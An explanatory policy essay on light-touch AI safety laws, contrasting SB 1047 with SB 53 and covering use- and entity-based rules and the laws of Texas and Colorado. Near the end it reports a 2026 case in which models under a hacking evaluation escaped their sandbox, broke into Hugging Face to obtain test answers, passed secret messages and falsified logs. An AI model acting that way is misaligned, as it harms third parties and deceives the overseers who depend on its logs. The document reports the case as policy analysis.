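# Light-touch AI safety measures that optimist policy writers accept

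## Who the optimist policy writers are and what they reject

Light-touch AI safety measures are laws and policies meant to lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI while leaving companies free to build and release models without a government's permission. Some require companies to publish their safety plans. Others protect employees who report dangers, reward companies that pass a private audit, or make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. Many apply only to frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose models. The catastrophes include AI-assisted biological weapons, cyberattacks on power grids, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intent and the developer cannot reliably stop or correct it.

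Optimist policy writers are commentators who expect AI to do much good and oppose broad precautionary regulation of it. Some of them support light-touch safety measures, which people who consider AI's risks grave often support too, though they also want further measures. The optimists expressed both their support for light-touch measures and their opposition to broad regulation in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September that year.

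The label "light-touch" is disputed. Supporters of SB 1047 called their bill light-touch, but the policy analyst Dean Ball replied in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that it was sweeping. A later analysis for the California State Assembly applied the label to SB 53, a narrower bill that relied on disclosure.

### The writers

Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, expects very powerful AI soon. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". By superintelligence he means systems robustly better than people at all cognitive work. He thinks even these systems could not do everything by thought alone, because many problems need access to the physical world, and factories and equipment take years to replace.

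Ball thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that a model will turn on humanity of its own accord. He argues mostly from incentives: war is costly and businesses have been the most successful conquerors of modern times, so an AI that wanted power would do better to create economic value. This is fairly weak reassurance, since Ball concedes that a world of well-aligned, productive AI would be very hard to tell apart from a world of misaligned, productive AI. He also worries that AI could take over most cognitive work and leave ordinary people with little bargaining power. He still opposes most regulation because he thinks early rules are hard to undo and could lock society into a bad arrangement.

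In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption by people and firms. Electric dynamos did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their factories. They cite a similar gap for AI. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use amounted to 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

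Since the argument is about adoption, rapid technical progress does not refute it. A follow-up guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, says that neither disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to change one's mind about the argument. Evidence against it would have to be firms and institutions changing much faster than the writers expect. They also hold that AI's risks arise much more from deployment than from development.

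Ball now seems to disagree on that last point. In the June 2026 Cognitive Revolution episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he argued that companies will increasingly make their most important decisions before any public release, while they are using new models internally, including to build the next ones. Rules that start at deployment would miss those decisions.

Neil Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, is the most sceptical of the four about the danger. In *More on SB 53*, published in his newsletter Out of Control, he wrote that he thinks the catastrophic risks are small and that SB 53 would do little to reduce them. In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (2026), he urged Congress to turn a short White House framework into federal law.

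The label "optimist" covers one writer who expects superintelligence within a couple of decades, two who consider the usual concept of it incoherent, and one who mainly doubts that the danger is large. New evidence that AI is dangerous or advancing quickly would challenge different parts of their positions.

Ball's employers are relevant to judging his proposals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball* (2026) lists his positions. Before he entered government, he was a policy fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private certification of AI, and a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, where he worked during the SB 1047 debate of 2024. In 2025 he spent five months at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and was the main staff writer of America's AI Action Plan, published that July. He then became a senior fellow at the Foundation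 for American Innovation, a think tank that still listed him on 4 June 2026. Later that month he announced that he was joining OpenAI to build and lead a team called Strategic Futures.

He keeps the right to publish his own views, but he now works for OpenAI, which would be bound by the measures he favours. The company wants something similar. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, it treats the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as a foundation for Congress to build on.

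### Legal terms

Much of the dispute is about whether the law should act before or after harm occurs. *Ex ante* rules, such as licences, mandatory tests and duties to publish, require companies to take specific steps whether or not anyone gets hurt. Under *ex post* rules, companies choose their own precautions and must pay if those precautions fail.

Tort liability, the main example of the second kind, is the duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to others. Injured people enforce it through private lawsuits. Ball explains its two forms in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*. Under negligence, the injured party must show that the defendant was careless, which the court judges by asking what a reasonable person would have done. The phrase "reasonable care" comes from this standard. Under strict liability, defendants are liable even if they were careful. If a dog slips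 through a sound fence and damages the neighbour's car, its owner must still pay.

A safe harbor protects those who meet a stated standard from some legal liability. For example, a developer whose model passes an approved audit might face fewer lawsuits if someone later misuses the model. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. In his testimony for the hearing "AI at a Crossroads", Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute noted that Congress has used preemption for aviation, railroads and food and drug safety, and argued that it should do the same for AI.

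Narayanan and Kapoor think rules that apply before harm occurs work poorly for AI, because nobody can establish the risks well in advance of deployment. They rate liability somewhat higher, but they warn that causation is often uncertain and that fear of lawsuits can discourage development. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it.

Liability also works poorly when the harm is very large, because a lawsuit cannot deter someone who does not fear it or compensate for a million deaths. Ball joked about this to 80,000 Hours: "the terrorist is liable for the pandemic, and I look forward to suing them". He concluded that AI companies are responsible for mitigating some well-understood kinds of misuse.

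### What SB 1047 would have done

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill in February 2024. It was a model-based rule, meaning that its duties depended on a model's properties. The final version covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. It could also cover a company that spent over $10 million on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), if the fine-tuning passed a separate computing threshold.

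*Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a podcast discussion that included Ball, covers the bill's provisions. Before training a model, developers would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down promptly. Before release, they would have had to test whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent such harm at both stages and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have protected whistleblowers, made operators of large computing clusters verify their customers' identities, and set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

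SB 1047's enforcement provisions were milder than many opponents suggested. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the attorney general could seek fines for a lack of reasonable care only if the violation caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Otherwise, the state could only ask a court to order compliance.

The first draft was stricter, requiring developers to give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that their models could not cause such disasters. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, posted on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, Ball (2024) replied that nobody can guarantee how people will use a general-purpose tool. He called the bill's scenarios of models escaping and breaking the law "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". In October, after the veto, he told the Lawfare podcast that the risks were serious.

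### The objections

The training-compute threshold was the easiest part of SB 1047 to criticize. In September 2024, while the bill sat on Newsom's desk, OpenAI released its o1 models, which write out long hidden reasoning before they answer. Using more computing power at that stage improves their answers, so a developer can get better results without a larger training run. Ball pointed out that o1 led the benchmarks yet apparently fell below the bill's threshold. This is good evidence that a fixed number becomes outdated quickly, but weaker evidence against having a threshold at all, since a legislature can revise one or add other triggers. Chilson, by contrast, objected that SB 53 spared low-revenue companies its strictest duties, although a model of a given size is no safer because a small firm trained it.

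In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) raised a different complaint, about the liability provisions. They asked whether OpenAI would have caused the damage if a Russian speaker used ChatGPT to write a phishing email to an American power plant. Investigators may not have a record of what the attacker asked the model. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would have been the most exposed because they cannot watch what users do. Ball acknowledged that the drafters removed the shutdown duty for open models. Kevin Frazier, a law professor on the same podcast, added that anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model would still have become a developer with a shutdown duty.

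Behind this lay a worry about who would settle the open technical questions. Courts can apportion blame for a car crash because everyone roughly understands the difference between failed brakes and a distracted driver. Ball and Rozenshtein argued that no such understanding exists for AI models, so a jury asked whether a developer took reasonable care would be inventing the standard. Ball's later essay on liability offers the weedkiller Roundup as a warning. A San Francisco jury awarded a groundskeeper with cancer $289 million, which appeals cut to $21 million, although the US Environmental Protection Agency rated the chemical an unlikely carcinogen. (The case is less clear-cut than he makes it: the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed the chemical as a probable carcinogen in 2015.)

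Ball's history also fits SB 1047 imperfectly. He blames a broad expansion of liability, with strict liability at its centre, for most of the damage he describes, from the disappearance of vaccine makers to unaffordable insurance for day-care centres. SB 1047 used a reasonable care standard, which he calls much more lenient. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* defended the bill by arguing that tort law already obliges AI developers to take reasonable care and that the bill largely clarified what this means. Ball agrees that AI companies face liability today. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, goes further and argues that the flexibility of negligence makes it a good fit for general-purpose models. The bill clearly added a power for the state to go to court before anything had gone wrong, and disagreement over that power comes from different views of how likely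 disaster is.

Ball and Rozenshtein wrote that anyone convinced of a substantial near-term risk of catastrophe should consider SB 1047 "a good bet". But they objected to one state making that judgement for the whole country, and they wanted Congress to preempt state rules on model development. They proposed a presumption that the user is responsible, which a plaintiff could overturn with evidence, rather than blanket immunity. Ball has since come to view the states more favourably. In June 2026 he praised them as places to test policy and singled out the similar transparency provisions in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

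Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy, the state cannot legitimately restrict people on the basis of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, this principle motivated many of the scholars who opposed the California bill. It gives some reason to oppose licensing. It gives less guidance when waiting for agreement is dangerous, because a government that waits is also relying on a contested belief about the risk.

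### What they accept

The day after the veto, Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 into separate measures and named audits, whistleblower protection and transparency as candidates. He argued that the whole debate had depended on where AI capabilities were heading, which the companies knew far more about than anyone outside them. Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that help whichever forecast proves right, and they reach an overlapping list.

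| Measure | Who endorses it | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety practices | Ball; Narayanan and Kapoor | Ball preferred a federal rule in 2024; Narayanan and Kapoor would cover developers of "high-stakes" systems |
| Whistleblower protection | Ball; Narayanan and Kapoor; Chilson | Chilson wants tighter limits on emergency court orders and protection for privileged documents |
| Outside audits | Ball | Tentative in 2024: of models, or at least of safety plans |
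| Private certification | Ball | The subject of his own proposal of 2025 |
| Reporting of harmful incidents | Narayanan and Kapoor | Useful on any forecast |
| Legal protection for researchers | Narayanan and Kapoor | Useful on any forecast |
| Defences against particular threats | Narayanan and Kapoor; Ball | Ball backs mandatory screening of DNA and RNA synthesis orders |
| Rules on particular uses | Narayanan and Kapoor; Ball | Ball only after demonstrated harm, as with malicious deepfakes |

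These endorsements differ in strength. Ball said in 2024 only that audits and whistleblower protection "could potentially" be worth passing separately, but he called publishing safety plans a good idea. Chilson's support is the most limited. He judged that SB 53's costs outweighed its benefits for companies of every size, and he accepted its whistleblower protections only in a narrower form because he feared employees could use them to block ordinary layoffs.

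## Rules on uses, on models or on companies

Many critics of SB 1047 thought training compute was a poor basis for legal duties, but they disagreed about what should replace it. A use-based rule applies to what a person or firm does with AI, whichever model they use. An entity-based rule applies to a large AI developer as a company and can cover its internal conduct as well as its products. Thierer and Chilson favour rules on uses. Ball leaned the same way in 2024, but by July 2025 he had concluded that, for the most advanced systems, the law should focus on the company.

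### The case for regulating uses

Using a chatbot to cheat a pensioner is fraud, which is illegal whatever the tool. Supporters of use-based rules think most AI harms are likewise already illegal. Thierer told Congress in September 2025 that states can already punish harmful uses of AI under general laws. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which had confirmed that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws cover AI. *Adam Thierer Testimony*, his statement for another House hearing, adds product recalls, product defect law and common law remedies to the list. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recounts how regulators applied existing rules to predictive software in hiring, credit and housing for years before ChatGPT.

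In *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that regulators who wait before adding more law can still act later, with better information. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, likewise want government to apply existing law while it gathers evidence. This argument works only if the early harms are small enough to learn from.

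In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) went further and asked Congress to limit the liability of general-purpose model developers when third parties misuse their models, and to separate it from the liability of firms that deploy AI applications. He wanted to protect competition, since the risk of lawsuits discourages startups. But the change would also give developers less reason to make misuse difficult, and general law is hard to enforce against a hacker in a country that will not extradite him.

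Model-based rules can also go out of date as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047's drafters added the $100 million threshold because critics expected falling costs to bring ordinary models over the threshold of 10^26 operations. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) points out that the dollar figure creates the opposite problem. At first, a training run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million. If the price of computing halves, the same run costs $50 million, and the law no longer covers the model it produces.

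Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that the operations used in training are hard to count. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a regulator must decide whether to count the repeated work. Developers also use computing power to generate training data, and that computing power might or might not count. If future models keep learning after release, all the computing used to run them could count as training. Two states could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be subject to the law in one and exempt in the other.

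Regular updates would help, and the research institute LawAI called them necessary in its comments on a draft California report. It noted that the final SB 1047 had almost no mechanism for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that updates would be enough, because methods like o1's make training compute a poorer guide to what a model can do, but they concede that nobody has found a better technical measure. A law could instead apply only to models with demonstrably dangerous properties, but that would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

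Ball also objected on political grounds. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written during the SB 1047 debate, he imagined a state agency that polices catastrophic risks from models. Few such risks appear, so its staff have little to do. Then parents start using AI to teach their children at home, teachers' unions object, and legislators turn to the one agency with power over the models. Ball expected such an agency to find grounds to investigate and to be rewarded with more staff and authority. One reader replied that having no agency could be worse, because legislators would write a broader law in the panic after a scandal. Ball gave no historical example to support his prediction, and the same pressures would affect an agency that supervised companies.

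### General law and advance duties

The label "use-based" covers two very different policies. A state can enforce general law against people who misuse AI, which adds no duties for lawful users. It can also place new duties on every firm that uses AI for a certain purpose, such as screening job applicants, before anyone has suffered harm. Both fit the definition in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, which found that roughly three-quarters of the state AI bills it examined dealt with uses. The survey also warns that the label can mislead. A fraud law that makes model developers liable for their customers' fraud is nominally about use, but it forces developers to change how they build models.

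Ball and Ramakrishnan used a Texas bill, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709*, to show how burdensome advance duties can be. It covered developers, distributors and business users of AI. They would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to things like loans, health care or jobs. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that minor steps towards the final choice counted too. When a company advertises a job on social media, the site's algorithm decides who sees the post, so the company might have needed an impact assessment. (Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a small business here, although by their own account the bill exempted small businesses. The point holds for larger ones.)

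Ball and Ramakrishnan worried most that the rules would slow adoption. Firms would have had to answer technical questions that AI researchers struggle with. They expected some firms to avoid AI altogether and others to leave every decision about it to senior managers. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a general-purpose technology brings the largest gains when many people experiment with it. Thierer objects to mandatory audits and impact assessments for similar reasons, and he fears that states will adopt dozens of conflicting definitions of terms such as "high risk" and "consequential decision".

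People who favour use-based rules attacked bills that regulate uses because they wanted to punish wrongdoers and leave everyone else alone. HB 1709, for example, would have created paperwork mainly for firms that had done nothing wrong.

### Texas

HB 1709 stalled in March 2025, and Texas legislators passed a much narrower bill under the same title, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA). Governor Greg Abbott signed it that June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In a statement attached to the signed bill, he noted that Congress might still bar states from enforcing such rules.

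Most of the bans in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* depend on intent. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that deliberately aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A hiring tool that rejects far more women than men does not break this law for that reason alone, because under the act a disparate impact is not enough to prove intent. Other provisions ban systems built solely to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. The act imposes few duties in advance, and the main one requires government agencies and health care providers to tell people when they use AI.

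The attorney general enforces the act and must first give the accused 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a fixable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an unfixable one. A company is not liable when someone else uses its system in a banned way, or when it discovers a violation through its own testing. The act therefore follows the principle that the wrongdoer should bear the duty, and removes a reason for companies to avoid testing.

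Chilson reads TRAIGA as even more favourable to model developers. In *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, he argues that state laws on AI "developers" mostly concern the many firms that build products on models, rather than the few that train them. He adds that TRAIGA prohibits any enforcement against model development. That overstates the text, which bars civil penalties over a system that has not been deployed but does not bar court orders.

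### Colorado

Colorado first imposed duties that applied before any harm occurred, then withdrew the heaviest of them. Its AI Act of 2024 was the first comprehensive state law on AI. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the act required annual impact assessments and imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers of "high-risk" systems and on deployers, the firms that put such systems to use. The act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system unlawfully disadvantages a protected group.

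The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that they failed to agree in 2025 and only postponed the act from February to June 2026. Thierer, who attacked the law in *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation*, noted that Polis had asked Congress to preempt laws like it. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

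The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and how it should not be used. Deployers must notify people before using AI to materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public benefits. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain what part AI played. That person can then have incorrect data corrected and ask for a human to review the decision, where this is commercially reasonable.

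Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* also notes a change in liability. The old law used joint and several liability, under which an injured person can collect the full sum from any one defendant. The new one uses comparative fault, so each defendant pays only its own share.

These changes address much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of HB 1709. The new law excludes advertising, so a company that posts a job on social media has nothing to file. It also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, describes the result as a repeal of significant parts of the original act.

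The remaining notices are worth having even if one prefers to rely on general law. A rejected job applicant can sue under civil rights law only if she suspects discrimination, and she may not know that software ranked her. A duty to tell her costs far less than an annual impact assessment and makes existing law easier to enforce.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules by the same date. Enforcement may start later because, according to LawFuel in mid-2026, the court's stay also covers the new law. The stay lasts until 14 days after the judge rules on an injunction request from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which will file the request only after the state finishes its rules.

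### The case for regulating companies

Neither state's law does much to address catastrophic risks. Thierer does not expect use-based rules to cover everything. He would stop states from regulating frontier models and leave those models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. He is also open to federal transparency requirements or tailored liability rules.

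Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should start with the company because some of the worst risks arise inside it before any customer gets access to a model. A foreign government might steal a valuable, poorly guarded training method. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Or the company might rely on a new model to monitor its security without realizing that the model's goals differ from those its developers intended. Rules for customers cannot prevent any of this. Deceptive behaviour can also develop during training, and users can do little to detect it. Rules about models also miss some of these cases, since stolen methods and disloyal employees are not features of a model.

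Risks can also come from combining models. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable autonomous model that has no knowledge of dangerous biology and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Together they could create a danger that neither poses alone, and a law that covered only the stronger model would miss it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so American law regulates drugs mainly product by product. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so much of the law applies to the bank itself. AI services seem closer to banking, because developers keep changing them and must keep watching for new attacks.

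Their sample trigger is a company's spending. It would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The research counts if it involves broadly trained models intended to have general abilities comparable to or better than typical human cognition. A covered company would have duties across all its frontier work, including security, testing and the internal use of models.

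Ball and Ramakrishnan support some meaningful transparency but otherwise take no position on how strict the duties should be. They describe a range from disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. For example, the law could require a company to report at regular intervals on any dangerous new behaviour it has found and on the tests it has run. Nobody would then have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one, which is a difficulty for laws that require a report with each release.

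A company might try to avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts already deal with this tactic in corporate, labour and banking law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

Spending, like computing power, is only a proxy for danger. If training became much cheaper, a company could reach the frontier for less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies change more slowly than their technology, so legislators would need to revise the trigger less often. This is plausible, and a company's accounts are easier to check than the operations in a training run. But their definition depends on a comparison with "typical human cognition", which lawyers could dispute at length.

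They concede that some of a company's duties would have to concern its models, and that a legislature could begin with a hybrid law. Such a law might apply to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and regulate the company's conduct as a whole. They call this a sensible intermediate step. The frontier laws that states have since passed are similar, since they define a frontier developer by computing power and often by revenue.

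Ball and Ramakrishnan make more significant concessions to use-based rules. They leave narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, outside their proposal and accept that some harmful uses may need new laws. They also admit that regulating a few large companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models. Governments might then consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think such limits would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure but write that they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

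### Monitored access

Kristian Stout, who directs innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics, argues in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) that the danger usually comes from particular capabilities and the people who can get access to them. He therefore considers oversight of whole systems imprecise, and he makes the same complaint about private verifiers. He wants clear, enforceable rules against specific kinds of misuse, with companies free to operate within them.

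Stout suggests a second safeguard for the most sensitive capabilities. Under "know your customer" rules, banks must verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. AI providers could similarly check who wants their most powerful cyber tools and look for unusual patterns of use. Stout calls this "at least worth considering" and accepts that it raises concerns of its own. He expects much of the protection to come from defensive AI that ordinary firms and individuals run themselves.

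Customer checks have a clear advantage over lawsuits because a provider can stop a suspicious customer before the damage is done. But they still impose a small advance duty on developers. Someone also has to test each model to find out which capabilities are sensitive, which brings back some of the model evaluation that use-based rules were supposed to avoid. The checks work only when customers use a model through the provider's servers. They have no effect when someone downloads an open-weight model, or when a company loses control of a system that no outside customer has used.

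### One cyberattack under each kind of rule

Suppose a customer pays for access to a frontier model and claims to be testing his own company's network. He uses the model's answers to break into an electricity company and causes $600 million in damage.

| Rule | Who owes a duty | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law on misuse | The attacker | He must not break into the network | The state can prosecute him, and the electricity company can sue him |
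| Advance duties on deployers, as in Colorado's 2026 law | Firms that use AI in decisions about people's jobs, loans and similar matters | Nothing that bears on hacking | Nothing that bears on hacking |
| Model-based rule, as in SB 1047 | The developer, if the model exceeds the thresholds | It must secure and test the model and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The state can seek fines if a lack of care caused or materially enabled the damage |
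| Entity-based rule, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose | The developer, if its spending exceeds the trigger | At a minimum, it must regularly disclose dangerous capabilities and its precautions | The penalty depends on the statute |
| Monitored access, as Stout suggests | The company that provides access | It checks the customer's identity and watches for suspicious use | Its records may help investigators find him |

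TRAIGA would probably add nothing here. It bans systems meant to encourage people to commit crimes, but this attacker had already decided to commit one and used a general-purpose tool. Even if he had broken the act, the developer would not be liable for his conduct.

Small changes to the facts can change which rules apply. If the damage came to $50 million and nobody died, SB 1047's fines would probably not apply, because the bill's damage threshold is $500 million. If the attacker used a small model from a large developer, the model might fall below SB 1047's thresholds for models, but an entity-based rule would still cover the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1 that was still strong at coding.

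If a hacker attacked from abroad, general law might never reach him, and the developer's precautions would matter much more. If he ran a startup's open-weight model on his own computer, only the law against hacking would still apply, because no provider could monitor him and the startup would probably fall below both SB 1047's thresholds and the $1 billion trigger.

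## California's SB 53 and required disclosure by frontier developers

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills. Training compute determines which developers SB 53 covers, but many of its duties concern the company's conduct as a whole, so it resembles the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan called a sensible intermediate step. It drops SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. Large developers must instead publish how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they have published, and report certain accidents to the state.

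### Who must comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs). It excludes computing used to answer questions, so the act only partly fixes the weakness that OpenAI's o1 exposed in SB 1047.

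A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework. Smaller ones must still publish a basic report with each new model and report serious incidents, but the act sets no fine for those that fail to do so, because its clause on fines covers only large developers.

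Legislators expected the definitions to become outdated, so from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review them every year and recommend changes. This goes further than SB 1047 did but is still fairly weak, because the department can only advise and the legislature would have to amend the act.

### What they must publish

The main document is a frontier AI framework, a company's plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also explain how the company manages risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

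Each company decides what its framework contains. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A company could apparently meet the requirement to address outside assessors by writing that it uses none. But once a company has published a framework, failing to follow it is a violation. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

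Whenever a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. For small developers, the report covers basics such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can include this in the system card, the technical document companies commonly publish with a model.

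Companies may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act does not require them to send that text to the state, and it does not assign anyone to check the redactions. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

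SB 53 requires large developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models the public may never see. Summaries are due every three months unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. They are confidential. Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), a commentary published by LawAI, that if a law requires companies to report assessments but sets no minimum for them, companies have a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones. SB 53 limits this somewhat, because a company that promises regular assessments in its framework must carry them out.

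The fine for violating SB 53 depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For any company large enough to be subject to the fine, that maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Separate provisions of the law protect employees who report dangers.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act recognizes four kinds of incident:

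- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The act defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
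- The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Many incidents fall outside these categories. If spies stole the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft. The developer also would not have to report an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that escaped and did $900 million in damage, provided the agent hurt nobody and had not deceived its developer. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. Thousands of small frauds costing more than $1 billion in total would probably not qualify either, because the act refers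 to a single incident.

A case in the summer of 2026 tested the definition. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico report quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

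Arnold and Llerena went through the definition clause by clause that month. They ruled out the first three categories because those require physical injury or enormous damage. They thought the fourth category's exception for tests arguably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception. But nobody had said publicly whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. They considered the last condition the hardest to meet, because a break-in with limited financial harm falls far short of mass casualties.

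On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to establish. The case against reporting now seems to depend mostly on whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that this reverses the order, since a government collects incident reports partly to find out whether risk has increased.

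Even if the incident had been reportable, the state would have learned little from the report. A report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. The public learned far more because Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI explained its role five days later, and OpenAI then let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. But OpenAI set the investigation's limits. The researchers could examine only 18 days of events, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked.

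### Why Ball supports it and others do not

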